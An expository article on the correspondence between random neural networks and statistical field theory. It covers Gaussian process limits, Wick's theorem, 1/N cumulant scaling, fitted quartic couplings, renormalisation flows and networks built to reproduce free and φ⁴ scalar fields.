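# Field-theory descriptions of neural networks: the NN/QFT correspondence, layer symmetries and the 1/N expansion

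## What do a random neural network and a field theory have in common?

A neural network is a function with very many adjustable constants. Training sets these constants so that the function does something useful, such as telling pictures of cats from other pictures. Before training, a computer sets them to random numbers, so an untrained network is a random function, and each run of the program produces a different one. In physics, a field theory describes quantities that have a value at every point of some space, such as the magnetisation inside a piece of iron. A statistical field theory assigns a probability to every possible configuration of those values.

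Both subjects therefore study probability distributions over many related numbers, and in both the distribution is often close to a Gaussian, the bell curve. Physicists have many methods for distributions that are nearly Gaussian. The "NN/QFT correspondence" (neural networks and quantum field theory) is the usual name for the attempt to apply those methods to neural networks.

### The network and its random start

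The simplest deep network is the fully connected one, or multilayer perceptron. It has L layers of N neurons each; L is the depth and N the width. In the notation of Jefferson and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Deep neural networks as lattice gauge theories*, the rule that leads from one layer to the next is

h_{ℓ+1} = W_{ℓ+1} φ(h_ℓ) + b_{ℓ+1},  h_0 = x.

Here x is the input and h_ℓ is the list of N pre-activations in layer ℓ. The activation function φ, for instance tanh, acts on each of them separately. The matrix W_{ℓ+1} holds the weights and the vector b_{ℓ+1} the biases. For a single neuron i the rule reads h^i_{ℓ+1} = Σ_j W^{ij}_{ℓ+1} φ(h^j_ℓ) + b^i_{ℓ+1}: a weighted sum over all neurons of the layer below, plus a constant. One more weighted sum at the end turns the last hidden layer into the output f(x). (Many texts leave out φ at the very first step and feed x in directly.)

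Even small networks have many parameters. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a textbook by Dan Roberts and Sho Yaida with Boris Hanin, shows a network with four inputs, three hidden layers of five neurons each and one output, which has 91 parameters.

Weights and biases start at random values so that neurons in the same layer compute different things. If every weight and bias started at zero, all neurons in a layer would perform the same computation, and the layer would behave as if it had one neuron. The standard choice is to draw each weight independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, and each bias from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ_b². The Gaussian shape is mostly a convenience. According to the textbook, another distribution of weights with the same mean and variance changes the results only by an amount of order 1/N.

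The 1/N in the weight variance matters more, and two lines of algebra show why. Hold layer ℓ fixed and average over the weights and biases that lead out of it. Different weights are independent, so the average of W^{ij}W^{ik} is σ_w²/N when j = k and zero otherwise. In the square of the weighted sum only the diagonal terms survive:

⟨(h^i_{ℓ+1})²⟩ = (σ_w²/N) Σ_j φ(h^j_ℓ)² + σ_b².

The sum has N terms and the 1/N prefactor turns it into a mean, so the typical size of a pre-activation does not depend on the width. Without it, a network with N = 1000, σ_w = 1, no biases and φ(h) = h would multiply the squared signal by 1000 at every layer, or by 10³⁰ after ten layers. With 1/N² instead, the network would divide the squared signal by 1000 at every layer.

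The angle brackets stand for an ensemble average, meaning an average over all the networks obtained by redrawing the weights and biases. (In the line above, only one layer is redrawn.) Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, treats the ensemble as the basic object because the output of a single untrained network cannot be fundamental when there is no reason to prefer one random draw over another.

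A single wide network often comes close to the average over networks. With the layer below fixed, the N neurons of a layer are independent Gaussian variables, and the mean of their squares in one network has a relative standard deviation of √(2/N), about 4.5 per cent at N = 1000. Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021), in *The edge of chaos*, call such networks self-averaging. The mean within one network is still a different quantity from the average over networks, and confusing the two causes problems when one asks how networks differ from each other.

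### Gaussian variables and their action

Take one Gaussian variable u with mean zero and variance K. Its probability density is proportional to e^{−S(u)} with S(u) = u²/2K. Physicists call S the action; a statistician would call it the negative log-probability, up to a constant. To get averages out of it, add a source term Ju to the exponent and integrate:

Z(J) = ∫ du e^{−S(u)+Ju} = √(2πK) · e^{KJ²/2}.

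This is the partition function with a source J. Each derivative with respect to J brings down one factor of u. Two derivatives at J = 0, divided by Z(0), give ⟨u²⟩ = K, and four give ⟨u⁴⟩ = 3K². The source is used here only to extract averages.

The 3 in 3K² is the number of ways to sort four objects into pairs. Wick's theorem makes this general: for Gaussian variables with mean zero, the average of any product is a sum over all ways of pairing the factors, with one covariance for each pair. For four variables,

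⟨u_a u_b u_c u_d⟩ = K_ab K_cd + K_ac K_bd + K_ad K_bc.

An odd number of factors averages to zero. Six factors have 15 pairings and eight have 105.

To apply the theorem to a simple case, let u and v each have variance 1, and let ⟨uv⟩ = 1/2. The four factors in u²v² can be paired in three ways. Pairing u with u and v with v contributes 1, and each of the two ways of pairing every u with a v contributes 1/4. So ⟨u²v²⟩ = 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.5, compared with 1 if u and v were independent.

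Physicists call the average ⟨uv⟩ a propagator, or two-point function, which is the average product of a field's values at two places. The action contains the inverse of the covariance matrix, so for this pair S = (2/3)(u² − uv + v²). Converting between a propagator and an action therefore requires inverting a matrix.

The cross term uv couples u and v, but a change of variables removes it. In terms of s = (u+v)/√2 and d = (u−v)/√2, the same action is s²/3 + d², a sum of two separate pieces, so s and d are independent. Every quadratic action can be separated this way, and physicists call such a theory free. A theory is interacting when its action has terms beyond the quadratic. In general no rotation then separates the variables, so the textbook explains interaction as the breakdown of statistical independence.

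Cumulants, which physicists call connected correlators, measure how far a distribution is from being free. The fourth cumulant of a variable with a symmetric distribution is ⟨u⁴⟩ − 3⟨u²⟩², the fourth moment minus the value Wick's theorem gives for a Gaussian with the same variance. It and all higher cumulants vanish for a Gaussian. For a coin toss with values +1 and −1, the fourth cumulant is 1 − 3 = −2.

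Random networks have non-zero cumulants for a simple reason. Two neurons i and j in one layer take their inputs from the same layer below. With that layer fixed they are independent Gaussians with a common variance V, which is the right-hand side of the formula for ⟨(h^i_{ℓ+1})²⟩ above. But V itself changes from one draw of the network to the next. Averaging over it leaves the two neurons uncorrelated, ⟨h^i h^j⟩ = 0, while their squares are correlated:

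⟨(h^i)²(h^j)²⟩ − ⟨(h^i)²⟩⟨(h^j)²⟩ = ⟨V²⟩ − ⟨V⟩².

Suppose V is 0.9 in half of the networks and 1.1 in the other half. Then the right-hand side is 0.01, and the fourth cumulant of a single neuron is three times that, 0.03. When one neuron is large in magnitude, the other is a little more likely to be large too, although their signs are independent. The two neurons interact, in the physicist's sense, through their shared inputs, even though no weight connects them.

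V contains a mean over N neurons, so its variance falls off as 1/N. At infinite width, V stops fluctuating, the cumulants vanish and the theory is free (the Gaussian process limit, covered in the next section). At large but finite width the network is a weakly interacting theory with 1/N as its small parameter.

### What a Feynman diagram counts

Interacting theories rarely allow exact answers, so one expands around the free one. A single variable is enough to show how. Add a small quartic term to the Gaussian action with K = 1:

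S(u) = u²/2 + (g/24) u⁴.

To first order in g, the factor e^{−gu⁴/24} is 1 − gu⁴/24. The variance under the new distribution is then a ratio of two averages over the old one:

⟨u²⟩ = (⟨u²⟩₀ − (g/24)⟨u⁶⟩₀) / (1 − (g/24)⟨u⁴⟩₀),

where the subscript 0 marks averages over the Gaussian. Wick's theorem gives ⟨u⁶⟩₀ = 15 and ⟨u⁴⟩₀ = 3.

Now draw the fifteen pairings. The quartic term becomes a point with four legs, called a vertex. The two factors of u whose average one wants become two loose ends. A pairing joins all six into three lines, and each line stands for a propagator, here equal to 1. Only two shapes appear:

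- In 3 of the 15 pairings the loose ends join each other, and the vertex closes on itself in a figure of eight. The contribution is −3g/24 = −g/8.
- In the other 12, each loose end joins a leg of the vertex, and the two remaining legs join to form a loop. The contribution is −12g/24 = −g/2.

The denominator is 1 − g/8, and to this order dividing by it removes the figure of eight, leaving ⟨u²⟩ = 1 − g/2. A Feynman diagram is shorthand for a group of pairings with the same shape, and the number in front of it is the number of those pairings, divided here by the 24 in the action. Diagrams with a piece detached from the loose ends can be left out because they always cancel against the partition function.

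The same counting gives the fourth cumulant. With four loose ends, 24 of the 105 pairings connect each end to a different leg of the vertex, which gives −24g/24 = −g. Physicists call this contribution tree level because its diagram has no closed loop, while the −g/2 in the variance is a loop correction. The textbook does the calculation for any number of variables, with the same counts of 3 and 12, and again finds that the quartic coupling in the action fixes the fourth cumulant to leading order.

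The approximation is good only when the coupling g is small. At g = 0.1 the first-order formula gives 0.950, and numerical integration gives 0.956. Adding the second-order term, +2g²/3, brings the formula to 0.957. At g = 1 the first-order formula gives 0.5 and the second-order one 1.17, while the true value is 0.75, so extra terms do not help at that strength. According to the textbook, the fourth cumulants of wide networks are of order 1/N, the sixth of order 1/N², and so on, which makes it reasonable to stop after the first term or two.

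### Two fields in one network

The NN/QFT correspondence involves no quantum mechanics, despite its name. Grosvenor and Jefferson warn that "there is nothing fundamentally quantum at work" and suggest that "statistical field theory" would be a more accurate term, or quantum field theory in Euclidean signature. Quantum theory sums over possible histories with complex weights of the form e^{iS}. If one replaces time with an imaginary variable, the weight becomes e^{−S}, which can often be read as an ordinary probability, and time enters the formulas as another direction of space. The mathematics of Feynman diagrams still applies, but in a network, loop corrections describe random variation in the weights and biases. A Euclidean theory can be continued back to a true quantum theory only under extra conditions, which a random network does not automatically meet.

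The name also covers two constructions. Halverson, Maiti and Stoner (2020), in *Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory*, took the output function f(x) as the field. This field is defined on the space of inputs, so for a network that takes images as input, each possible image is a point. The propagator is ⟨f(x)f(x′)⟩, which measures how strongly the outputs at two inputs agree across the ensemble. Machine-learning researchers call this function the kernel.

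Grosvenor and Jefferson treat the hidden layers as the field instead. They fix the input and use depth as the theory's only dimension, a kind of time. The field has N components at each layer, one for each neuron, and the propagator connects neurons in two layers. Distance is defined along the depth, since layer 1 can influence layer 3 only through layer 2, but not between neurons in the same layer. Jefferson and Ramakrishnan, who extend this version, trace it to early work by Haim Sompolinsky and colleagues.

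| | Output function as field | Hidden layers as field |
|---|---|---|
| The field | f(x) | h_ℓ, with N components |
| Where it lives | the space of inputs | the depth of the network |
| What the propagator relates | outputs at two inputs | neurons in two layers |
| Role of the input x | a point in space | fixed external data |
| Origin of the action | a general form, with couplings fitted to experiments | the network equation |

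The last row shows what Grosvenor and Jefferson regard as the key difference between the 2020 and 2021 papers. Halverson and colleagues wrote down an action that general principles allow and measured its coefficients on simulated networks, whereas Grosvenor and Jefferson derived theirs from the equation that defines the network, which left no coefficients to fit.

Grosvenor and Jefferson report in a footnote that Roberts and Yaida doubted whether earlier papers under the NN/QFT name described field theories in the strict sense, because those papers had no well-defined continuum limit and no direct match between the parts of a network and the parts of a field theory. Grosvenor and Jefferson accept this criticism but keep the name for the general programme. They also note that Roberts and Yaida's own textbook, which uses many of the same tools, takes no continuum limit and contains no field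 theory.

The strength of the objection depends on what we require of a field theory. Halverson requires only an ensemble of functions and a way to compute their correlation functions, and every random network supplies both. The hidden-layer version comes closer to meeting the stricter standard, because each layer corresponds to a definite object in the theory and Grosvenor and Jefferson take a continuum limit along the depth. Jefferson and Ramakrishnan deliberately do not take that limit. They want to build in a discrete symmetry, the reshuffling of neurons within each layer, and they treat the network as a lattice with one site per layer.

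## How can a network's output be treated as a field?

The simplest network for the output-space version has one hidden layer of N neurons and a single output. It is also the network that Halverson and colleagues simulated in 2020. Take an input x with d components, and let the first-layer weights have variance σ_w²/d. Hidden neuron j turns its pre-activation h^j(x) into φ(h^j(x)), or φ_j(x) for short, and the output is

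f(x) = b + (1/√N) Σ_j w_j φ_j(x).

The factor 1/√N is outside the sum here, so each w_j has variance σ_w², and the full output weight w_j/√N has the usual variance σ_w²/N.

### The Gaussian process limit

At a fixed input, the N terms w_jφ_j(x) are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero. By the central limit theorem, their sum divided by √N approaches a Gaussian variable as N grows, whatever that distribution is, provided its variance is finite. The output bias b is already Gaussian. With several inputs x_1, …, x_k, each neuron contributes a list of k numbers, and the multivariate version of the theorem makes the k outputs jointly Gaussian. A random function with this property at every finite set of inputs is a Gaussian process. Radford Neal derived the limit for one hidden layer in the 1990s, and Greg Yang later extended it to networks built from most standard components,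 including convolutions and recurrent layers.

A Gaussian process with mean zero has nothing left to specify except its covariance. Multiply f(x) by f(x′) and average. As with the squared pre-activation earlier, only the diagonal terms survive, and the factor 1/N turns their sum into a mean:

K(x,x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² ⟨φ(h(x)) φ(h(x′))⟩.

This line does not require N to be large, so the kernel of a network with one hidden layer is exact at every width. Infinite width is necessary only for computing the higher averages from the kernel with Wick's theorem.

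Halverson and colleagues used three activation functions. Erf-net has the error function, an S-shaped curve, and ReLU-net has the function that is zero for negative h and equal to h for positive h. They designed the third, Gauss-net, for its simple kernel. Its neurons compute φ_j(x) = exp(h^j(x) − σ_b² − σ_w²|x|²/d), which leads to

K(x,x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² exp(−σ_w²|x − x′|²/2d).

This depends only on the distance between the inputs, so it stays the same when both inputs move by the same amount. Physicists call this translation invariance, and most of their field theories have it.

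### A dictionary for the output

The probability of a whole function f, in the Gaussian limit, is proportional to e^{−S₀} with the free action

S₀ = ½ ∫∫ f(x) Ξ(x,x′) f(x′) dx dx′, where ∫ K(x,x′) Ξ(x′,x″) dx′ = δ(x − x″).

The delta function δ corresponds to the identity matrix, so Ξ is the inverse of the kernel. On a finite set of inputs, the integrals become sums and Ξ becomes an ordinary inverse matrix. For example, in Gauss-net with d = 1, σ_w = 1 and no output bias, the outputs u and v at two inputs 1.18 apart each have variance 1, and their covariance is 1/2. Their action is therefore (2/3)(u² − uv + v²), as worked out earlier for a pair with this covariance.

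| Neural network | Field theory |
|---|---|
| input x | point in space |
| output f(x) | field |
| kernel K(x,x′) | propagator |
| negative log-probability of f | action |
| infinite width | free theory |
| departures from Gaussian statistics | interactions |
| coefficients of the non-Gaussian terms | coupling strengths |

The third row needs a qualification at finite width. In an ordinary interacting theory, physicists start with the free propagator and calculate how interactions change it. For these networks, the kernel is the exact two-point function, which already includes all such changes. Halverson and colleagues therefore drop all diagrams that would correct the propagator, because keeping them would count those corrections twice.

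### The fourth cumulant falls as 1/N

Cumulants of independent variables add, and multiplying a variable by c multiplies its fourth cumulant by c⁴. Each neuron's term carries a factor 1/√N, so it contributes 1/N² times the fourth cumulant of wφ, and N neurons together contribute 1/N times it. Since w is Gaussian, ⟨w⁴⟩ = 3σ_w⁴, and at a single input the result is

κ₄ = (3σ_w⁴/N) (⟨φ⁴⟩ − ⟨φ²⟩²).

The second bracket is the variance of φ², so κ₄ is never negative: a finite network has heavier tails than a Gaussian. With four different inputs the same steps give

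(σ_w⁴/N) (3⟨φ₁φ₂φ₃φ₄⟩ − ⟨φ₁φ₂⟩⟨φ₃φ₄⟩ − ⟨φ₁φ₃⟩⟨φ₂φ₄⟩ − ⟨φ₁φ₄⟩⟨φ₂φ₃⟩),

where φ₁ is the activation of one neuron at x₁, and so on. This is the expression that Halverson and colleagues reach by a longer route. They also find that the sixth cumulant falls as 1/N², and conjecture that the cumulant of order 2k falls as 1/N^{k−1}. For one hidden layer the addition rule proves it at once, since N terms of size N^{−k} add up to N^{1−k}. (In deeper networks the last hidden neurons depend on shared earlier ones, so the terms are no longer independent.)

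In a ReLU network, φ is zero half of the time, so if h has variance q, then ⟨φ²⟩ = q/2 and ⟨φ⁴⟩ = 3q²/2. Without an output bias, κ₄ is 15σ_w⁴q²/(4N), and the Gaussian value of the fourth moment is 3σ_w⁴q²/4. The fourth moment therefore exceeds its Gaussian value by a fraction 5/N, which is 25 per cent at width 20 and 0.5 per cent at width 1000.

### The experiments of 2020

Halverson and colleagues drew ten million networks of each type at each of ten widths from 2 to 1000, in 100 batches of 100,000. Each network took a single number as input, and they evaluated it at six values. They computed the two-, four- and six-point functions, which are the average products of the outputs at two, four or six inputs, and subtracted the predictions of Wick's theorem. They used the scatter between batches as the noise level.

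The two-point function agreed with the kernel at all widths, as it must. The four- and six-point functions differed from the Gaussian predictions in narrow networks, and the differences fell as 1/N until they were below the noise. The sixth cumulant fell as 1/N² in ReLU-net and Gauss-net, but in Erf-net it stayed below the noise at every width.

They then wrote down an action for the finite networks. Because f and −f are equally likely, only even powers can appear, and the term in f⁶ should matter less than the one in f⁴ by a factor of 1/N. That left

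S = S_G + λ ∫ f(x)⁴ dx,

where S_G is quadratic and f excludes the output bias, which is exactly Gaussian. To first order in λ, the four-point cumulant is

−24λ ∫ K_W(x₁,y) K_W(x₂,y) K_W(x₃,y) K_W(x₄,y) dy,

with K_W the kernel minus σ_b². It is the tree diagram with four legs again, except that the vertex now sits at an input y and one integrates over its position. Dividing the measured cumulant by −24 times the integral gives λ.

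This procedure gives one value of λ for each choice of four inputs, and the values were nearly equal. Halverson and colleagues used the mean to predict the six-point function without further fitting. They tested the prediction on Erf-net at width 5, ReLU-net at width 20 and Gauss-net at width 1000. In all three, the Gaussian prediction was too small, and adding the quartic term removed most of the difference. They describe the match for Gauss-net as excellent.

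One can check this against exact moments. For ReLU-net at width 20, the Gaussian part supplies 54 per cent of the six-point function, the quartic correction raises the total to 94 per cent, and the sixth cumulant supplies the rest. For Gauss-net at width 1000 and inputs near zero, the corresponding figures are 94 and 98 per cent. The single coupling therefore accounts for most of the non-Gaussian part in both cases, but in Gauss-net, whose exponential activation produces very heavy tails, the neglected sixth cumulant is still about half as large as the quartic correction.

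In a second test, Halverson and colleagues fitted three versions of the quartic term to the four-point function at one set of inputs and tested them on another. The versions were: a constant coupling; a coupling λ₀ + λ₂x² that varies with the input; and the varying coupling plus a non-local term, which multiplies f(x)² by f(y)² at two different inputs. The table gives the average error in the predicted departure from Gaussian statistics at the test inputs. Leaving out the quartic term would give an error of 100 per cent.

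| | Gauss-net | ReLU-net | Erf-net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test inputs | −0.01 to 0.01 | 0.2 to 1.2 | 0.002 to 0.012 |
| Constant coupling | 0.0145% | 0.0035% | 0.030% |
| Coupling varying with x² | 0.0144% | 0.0013% | 0.0042% |
| With non-local term | 0.0156% | 0.0012% | 0.037% |

The first row of the table largely explains why these errors are tiny. Over the whole range of Gauss-net inputs, K_W changes by only 0.02 per cent, so the six outputs of a network are almost the same number (and the fitting inputs were just the test inputs divided by √2). ReLU-net has a wider range, but Halverson and colleagues gave it no biases and only positive inputs, so it satisfies f(x) = x·f(1) exactly and all six outputs are multiples of one random number. The kernel matrix for these inputs therefore has no inverse, and the six outputs have no action in the sense of the dictionary.

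In ReLU-net, every possible coupling function gives the same dependence on the inputs, the product x₁x₂x₃x₄. With only a constant coupling, the best-fit value was 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹. When an x² term was added, the constant fell to 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ and the new term accounted for the whole effect, with equally good predictions. In Gauss-net, most of the effect moved from the constant to the non-local term. An accurate fit on such inputs is therefore weak evidence for any particular action.

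Halverson and colleagues conjectured that the coupling in Gauss-net would vary little because the kernel is translation invariant. They relied on technical naturalness, the principle that a quantity may stay small if setting it to zero restores a symmetry. The formula for κ₄ can be used to test this away from x = 0. With σ_w = σ_b = 1 and d = 1, ⟨φ²⟩ is 1 at every input but ⟨φ⁴⟩ is e^{4+4x²}. The fourth cumulant at x = 1 is therefore about 56 times its value at x = 0, while a constant coupling with this kernel would give the same value at both. The conjecture fails outside a small neighbourhood of zero because the finite network lacks the kernel's translation symmetry.

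The experiments still reasonably confirm the 1/N scaling and the diagram rules. Later papers mostly focused instead on designing networks to reproduce theories from physics. *Universality of Neural Network Field Theory* (2026) lists conformal field theories, φ⁴ theory and string theory among the results, and *Fermions and Supersymmetry in Neural Network Field Theories* (2025) is one of several such extensions.

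### Renormalisation, with two meanings of scale

The renormalisation group is a set of methods for finding how a theory changes with the scale of description. The usual method is coarse-graining, which averages over the finest variations of the field and absorbs their effect into new values of the couplings. Repeating this step produces a flow, which is a path through the space of possible actions.

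Halverson and colleagues introduced a flow because the ReLU kernel grows with the size of the input, which makes the integral over y infinite. They restricted the integral to inputs between −Λ and Λ and required predictions not to depend on Λ. The coupling must then fall as Λ^{−(d+4)}, and fits for d = 1, 2 and 3 gave this exponent. But the measured cumulant does not involve Λ, so the fitted coupling is a fixed number divided by an integral that grows as Λ^{d+4}. The exponent therefore confirms the form of the kernel and was almost certain to appear.

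In *Non-perturbative renormalization for the neural network-QFT correspondence*, Erbin, Lahoche and Ousmane Samary (2022) objected that such a cutoff limits the extent of the input space, whereas renormalisation normally concerns its resolution. They worked with Gauss-net and proposed two flows.

The first, which they call passive, starts from the fact that a computer stores inputs with finite precision, so they lie on a grid with some spacing a₀. One makes the grid coarser, averages over all variations of f that the new grid cannot resolve, and adjusts the couplings, while the network itself stays the same. In the resulting equations, coarse-graining makes the quartic coupling less important when the input has more than four components (a 28 by 28 pixel image has 784) and more important when it has fewer. However, the equations rely on being able to mix input components freely, as one can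 rotate directions in space, and Erbin and colleagues doubt that this makes sense for general data. They suggest using random tensor theories instead, which treat each component separately.

Their second flow, the active one, keeps the grid and changes the network. To see why the weight variance can act as a scale, split the output into waves with wave number p. The strength of each wave in the Gauss-net ensemble is proportional to

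exp(−p²/Λ²), with Λ² = 2σ_w²/d.

(This Λ limits wave numbers, not inputs.) Waves much shorter than 1/Λ hardly occur. For long waves, the inverse of this expression is proportional to Λ² + p², which is the form for an ordinary free particle field of mass Λ. Raising σ_w makes the random functions vary over shorter distances, just as raising a cutoff on wave numbers would. A change in the standard deviation of the weights therefore moves the ensemble along a flow, and Erbin and colleagues derived that the quartic coupling, which they write u₄ = 24λ, obeys

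σ_w du₄/dσ_w = (4 − d) u₄.

Knowing the coupling at one σ_w is then enough to calculate it at any other. A test of this with d = 1 used the same ten widths, values of σ_w from 1 to 20, and 30 batches of 30,000 networks. The coupling closely followed a power law in σ_w, even in very narrow networks.

When d = 1, the quartic coupling grows as σ_w³ in the flow equation but falls as σ_w increases in the appendix's numerical results. The two results are both correct, but they use different normalisations of the field. For inputs near zero, the fourth cumulant is proportional to σ_w⁴ and the integral of four kernels to σ_w⁷, so the measured coupling falls as σ_w⁻³. The flow equation uses a rescaled field √Z·f, with Z proportional to σ_w⁻³ chosen to give the p² term its standard coefficient. This rescaling divides the quartic coupling by Z², which multiplies it by a factor proportional to σ_w⁶,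 so the rescaled coupling grows as σ_w³.

The same calculation explains why the law holds even for narrow networks. With one hidden layer, the formulas for the cumulant and the kernel are exact at every width, so their ratio depends on σ_w in the same way whether or not the coupling is small. Erbin and colleagues were surprised that the law held at N = 2, where an expansion in a small coupling should fail, and offered their non-perturbative equations as the explanation instead.

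The simulations also showed that the quartic coupling is negative, as it must be when κ₄ is positive. An action that stops at a negative f⁴ term has no lower bound, so e^{−S} grows without limit for large f and cannot be a probability. The quartic action of 2020 can therefore be used only as the start of an expansion. *Renormalization in the neural network-quantum field theory correspondence* (2022), a shorter account by the same three authors, reports a small positive f⁶ coupling, which restores stability.

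Erbin and colleagues point out a deeper difference from physics, where one usually starts from a microscopic action and works out the large-scale behaviour. With a neural network, one knows part of the end result, the exact two-point function, and has to guess the action. Many actions lead to the same measurements within any given precision, so the inference yields a class of theories rather than a single theory.

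### Rebuilding the action from cumulants

*Neural Network Field Theories* (Demirtas, Halverson, Maiti and colleagues, 2023) gives a systematic way to construct the action from known cumulants instead of guessing it. The method is based on a series from statistics called the Edgeworth expansion.

One variable is enough to see the method. Let u have variance 1 and a small fourth cumulant κ₄, and neglect the higher ones. By the definition of cumulants,

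⟨e^{itu}⟩ = exp(−t²/2 + κ₄t⁴/24).

The left side is the Fourier transform of the probability density P(u), so inverting the transform recovers the density. To first order in κ₄ this gives

P(u) = (e^{−u²/2}/√(2π)) [1 + (κ₄/24)(u⁴ − 6u² + 3)],

and the negative logarithm is the action:

S(u) = (1 + κ₄/2) u²/2 − (κ₄/24) u⁴ + constant.

The quartic coefficient matches the earlier calculation in the other direction, where a term (g/24)u⁴ produced a fourth cumulant of −g. The quadratic coefficient also changes, by just enough to keep the variance at 1. This change is the difference between S₀ and S_G, which Halverson and colleagues had to introduce without calculating.

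For a field, every power of u becomes a product of outputs at separate inputs, and the quartic term is

−(1/24) ∫ G(y₁,y₂,y₃,y₄) Ξ(y₁,x₁) Ξ(y₂,x₂) Ξ(y₃,x₃) Ξ(y₄,x₄) f(x₁) f(x₂) f(x₃) f(x₄),

integrated over all eight positions, where G is the fourth cumulant. In diagrams, the cumulant now sits at the centre as the vertex, and four inverse kernels form its legs. An ordinary Feynman diagram has a coupling at the centre and kernels as legs. Demirtas and colleagues extend the rules to higher orders, so that one can continue the expansion as far as the known cumulants allow.

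The cumulants of a one-layer network follow from its activation function, so nothing has to be fitted. For Gauss-net at width 1000, the exact fourth cumulant near zero is 0.161. Dividing this by 24 times the integral of four kernels gives a local coupling of size 0.0053, compared with the 0.0046 that Halverson and colleagues obtained from ten million networks. Sampling noise of about 10 per cent accounts for most of the difference.

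The quartic term is non-local because its four outputs are evaluated at four different inputs. It reduces to the local form λ∫f(x)⁴dx only if G equals an integral over four kernels that meet at one point, and nothing in the structure of a neural network ensures that it does. *Viability of perturbative expansion for quantum field theories on neurons* (2025) also equates the effects of finite width with non-local interactions. Much of the power of field theory in physics comes from locality, which limits the possible interactions to a short list. When the coupling is a function of four inputs, the action contains as much detail as the cumulant used to build it and is no easier to handle.

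### Interactions at infinite width

The central limit theorem requires many terms, and they must be independent. Finite width violates the first condition. Demirtas and colleagues point out that violating independence instead can produce an interacting theory even when N is infinite.

Suppose every output weight shares a common random factor s, so that w_j = s·g_j with independent Gaussian g_j. For a given s, and without an output bias, the infinitely wide network is still a Gaussian process, with kernel s²K. Averaging over s gives the output at a single input a fourth cumulant of 3K² times the variance of s². The fluctuating variance V coupled the neurons of a layer earlier by the same mechanism, but its fluctuations shrink as the width grows, while those of s do not.

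This kind of dependence arises unintentionally in some standard architectures. In a transformer, the design behind large language models, an attention head computes one set of mixing weights and applies it to all its internal channels. *Neural Network Quantum Field Theory from Transformer Architectures* (2026) finds that the output of a single random head stays non-Gaussian at infinite width because the channels share these random weights. The sum over many independent heads becomes Gaussian again.

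The connection also works in reverse. Putting f = (1/√N) Σ_j w_jφ_j into a local term λ∫f⁴dx turns it into a sum over products of four weights,

(λ/N²) Σ w_i w_j w_k w_l ∫ φ_i(x) φ_j(x) φ_k(x) φ_l(x) dx,

so an interaction of the field is the same thing as a dependence among the output weights. *Neural Network Field Theory and the AdS/CFT Correspondence* (2026) uses this identity and notes that a local interaction does not lead to sparse couplings between weights: in general every weight couples to every other. Demirtas and colleagues had used the same idea to write φ⁴ theory as an infinitely wide network.

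### What the output leaves out

An action for f contains no hidden neurons, and *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes the two branches of the correspondence on this basis.

A theory of the output can miss large differences inside the network. For example, the exponential neurons of Gauss-net can be replaced by √2·cos(Wx + c), with the same Gaussian weights W and a phase c drawn uniformly between 0 and 2π. Averaging over c and then over W gives the same kernel, exp(−σ_w²|x − x′|²/2d). At infinite width the two ensembles therefore have the same free action and the same probability for every output, although the cosine neurons are bounded and the exponential ones are occasionally enormous. At finite width the first correction distinguishes them, since the fourth cumulants near x = 0 are 1.5/N for the cosine ensemble and 161/N for the exponential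 one (for σ_w = σ_b = 1). But this correction still does not describe what any single neuron does, or how a signal changes from one layer to the next.

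## Can a network be built to reproduce a chosen field theory?

Halverson (2021), in *Building Quantum Field Theories Out of Neurons*, reversed the direction of the correspondence: pick a field theory first, then look for an architecture and a distribution over its parameters that reproduce it. If f_θ is the function a network computes when its parameters have the values θ, every correlation function is an integral over parameters,

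⟨f(x₁)…f(x_n)⟩ = ∫ P(θ) f_θ(x₁)…f_θ(x_n) dθ,

and no action is necessary. The practical attraction is sampling. Physicists who simulate a field theory on a lattice know the action, but they usually have to generate configurations through a long chain of small random changes. If the parameters of a network are independent, each initialisation immediately gives a fresh configuration, as Demirtas and colleagues point out.

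### A free field made of cosines

The simplest target is the free scalar field, with action ½∫ f(−∇² + m²)f dx, where ∇² is the sum of second derivatives and m is the mass. The operator −∇² multiplies a wave with wave number k by k², so the propagator at that wave number is 1/(k² + m²). At large distances r, the correlation falls roughly as e^{−mr}, so the correlation length is 1/m.

Halverson's network has one hidden layer of cosine neurons:

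f(x) = (1/√N) Σ_j w_j A(k_j) cos(k_j·x + c_j).

The output weights w_j have mean zero and, here, variance 1. The phases c_j are uniform between 0 and 2π. The input weights k_j act as wave numbers and have a density P(k), and A is an amplitude that depends on k. To find the kernel, average over the phase first. The product of two cosines is half the cosine of the difference of their arguments plus half the cosine of the sum, and the second part averages to zero. That leaves

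K(x,x′) = ½ ∫ P(k) A(k)² cos(k·(x − x′)) dk.

The strength of each wave in the ensemble is therefore proportional to P(k)A(k)², and the free field requires

P(k) A(k)² = 2 / [(2π)^d (k² + m²)].

Halverson draws k uniformly from a ball of radius Λ and volume V, so P = 1/V. The remaining dependence on k is in the amplitude: A(k)² = 2V/[(2π)^d (k² + m²)]. Λ is a cutoff because the ensemble contains no wavelengths shorter than about 1/Λ. At infinite width the outputs are Gaussian, and the network is a free scalar field with this cutoff.

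Shifting all inputs by the same vector only changes the phases, which are uniformly distributed, and rotating the inputs only rotates k. Translation and rotation symmetry therefore hold at every width.

The condition fixes only the product of P and A². In one dimension, for example, a constant amplitude also works if k has the Cauchy density m/[π(k² + m²)], and then no cutoff is needed. The choice of P and A matters a great deal at finite width, though not at infinite width.

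### Adding the interaction

The standard interacting example is φ⁴ theory, named after the usual symbol for the field. (Here φ is the activation function, so the interaction is λf⁴/24.) Demirtas and colleagues keep the cosine architecture and multiply the parameter distribution by the interaction factor:

P(w,k,c) ∝ P₀(w,k,c) exp(−(λ/24) ∫ f(x)⁴ dx),

with the sum of cosines written out in place of f. If two descriptions of the free field agree, they still agree after both are multiplied by the same factor, so the step is nearly automatic. The neurons are no longer independent, so the interaction survives at infinite width. Since λ is positive, the new distribution can be normalised.

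To first order in λ, the twelve pairings that join both loose ends to the vertex change the propagator to

1/(p² + m²) − (λB/2)/(p² + m²)², with B = ∫ dk / [(2π)^d (k² + m²)].

To this order, that is the same as replacing m² by m² + λB/2, so the loop, which physicists call a bubble, shifts the mass. B grows with the cutoff, as log Λ in two dimensions and as Λ² in four. Renormalisation here means choosing the network's m² so that m² + λB/2 has the desired physical value.

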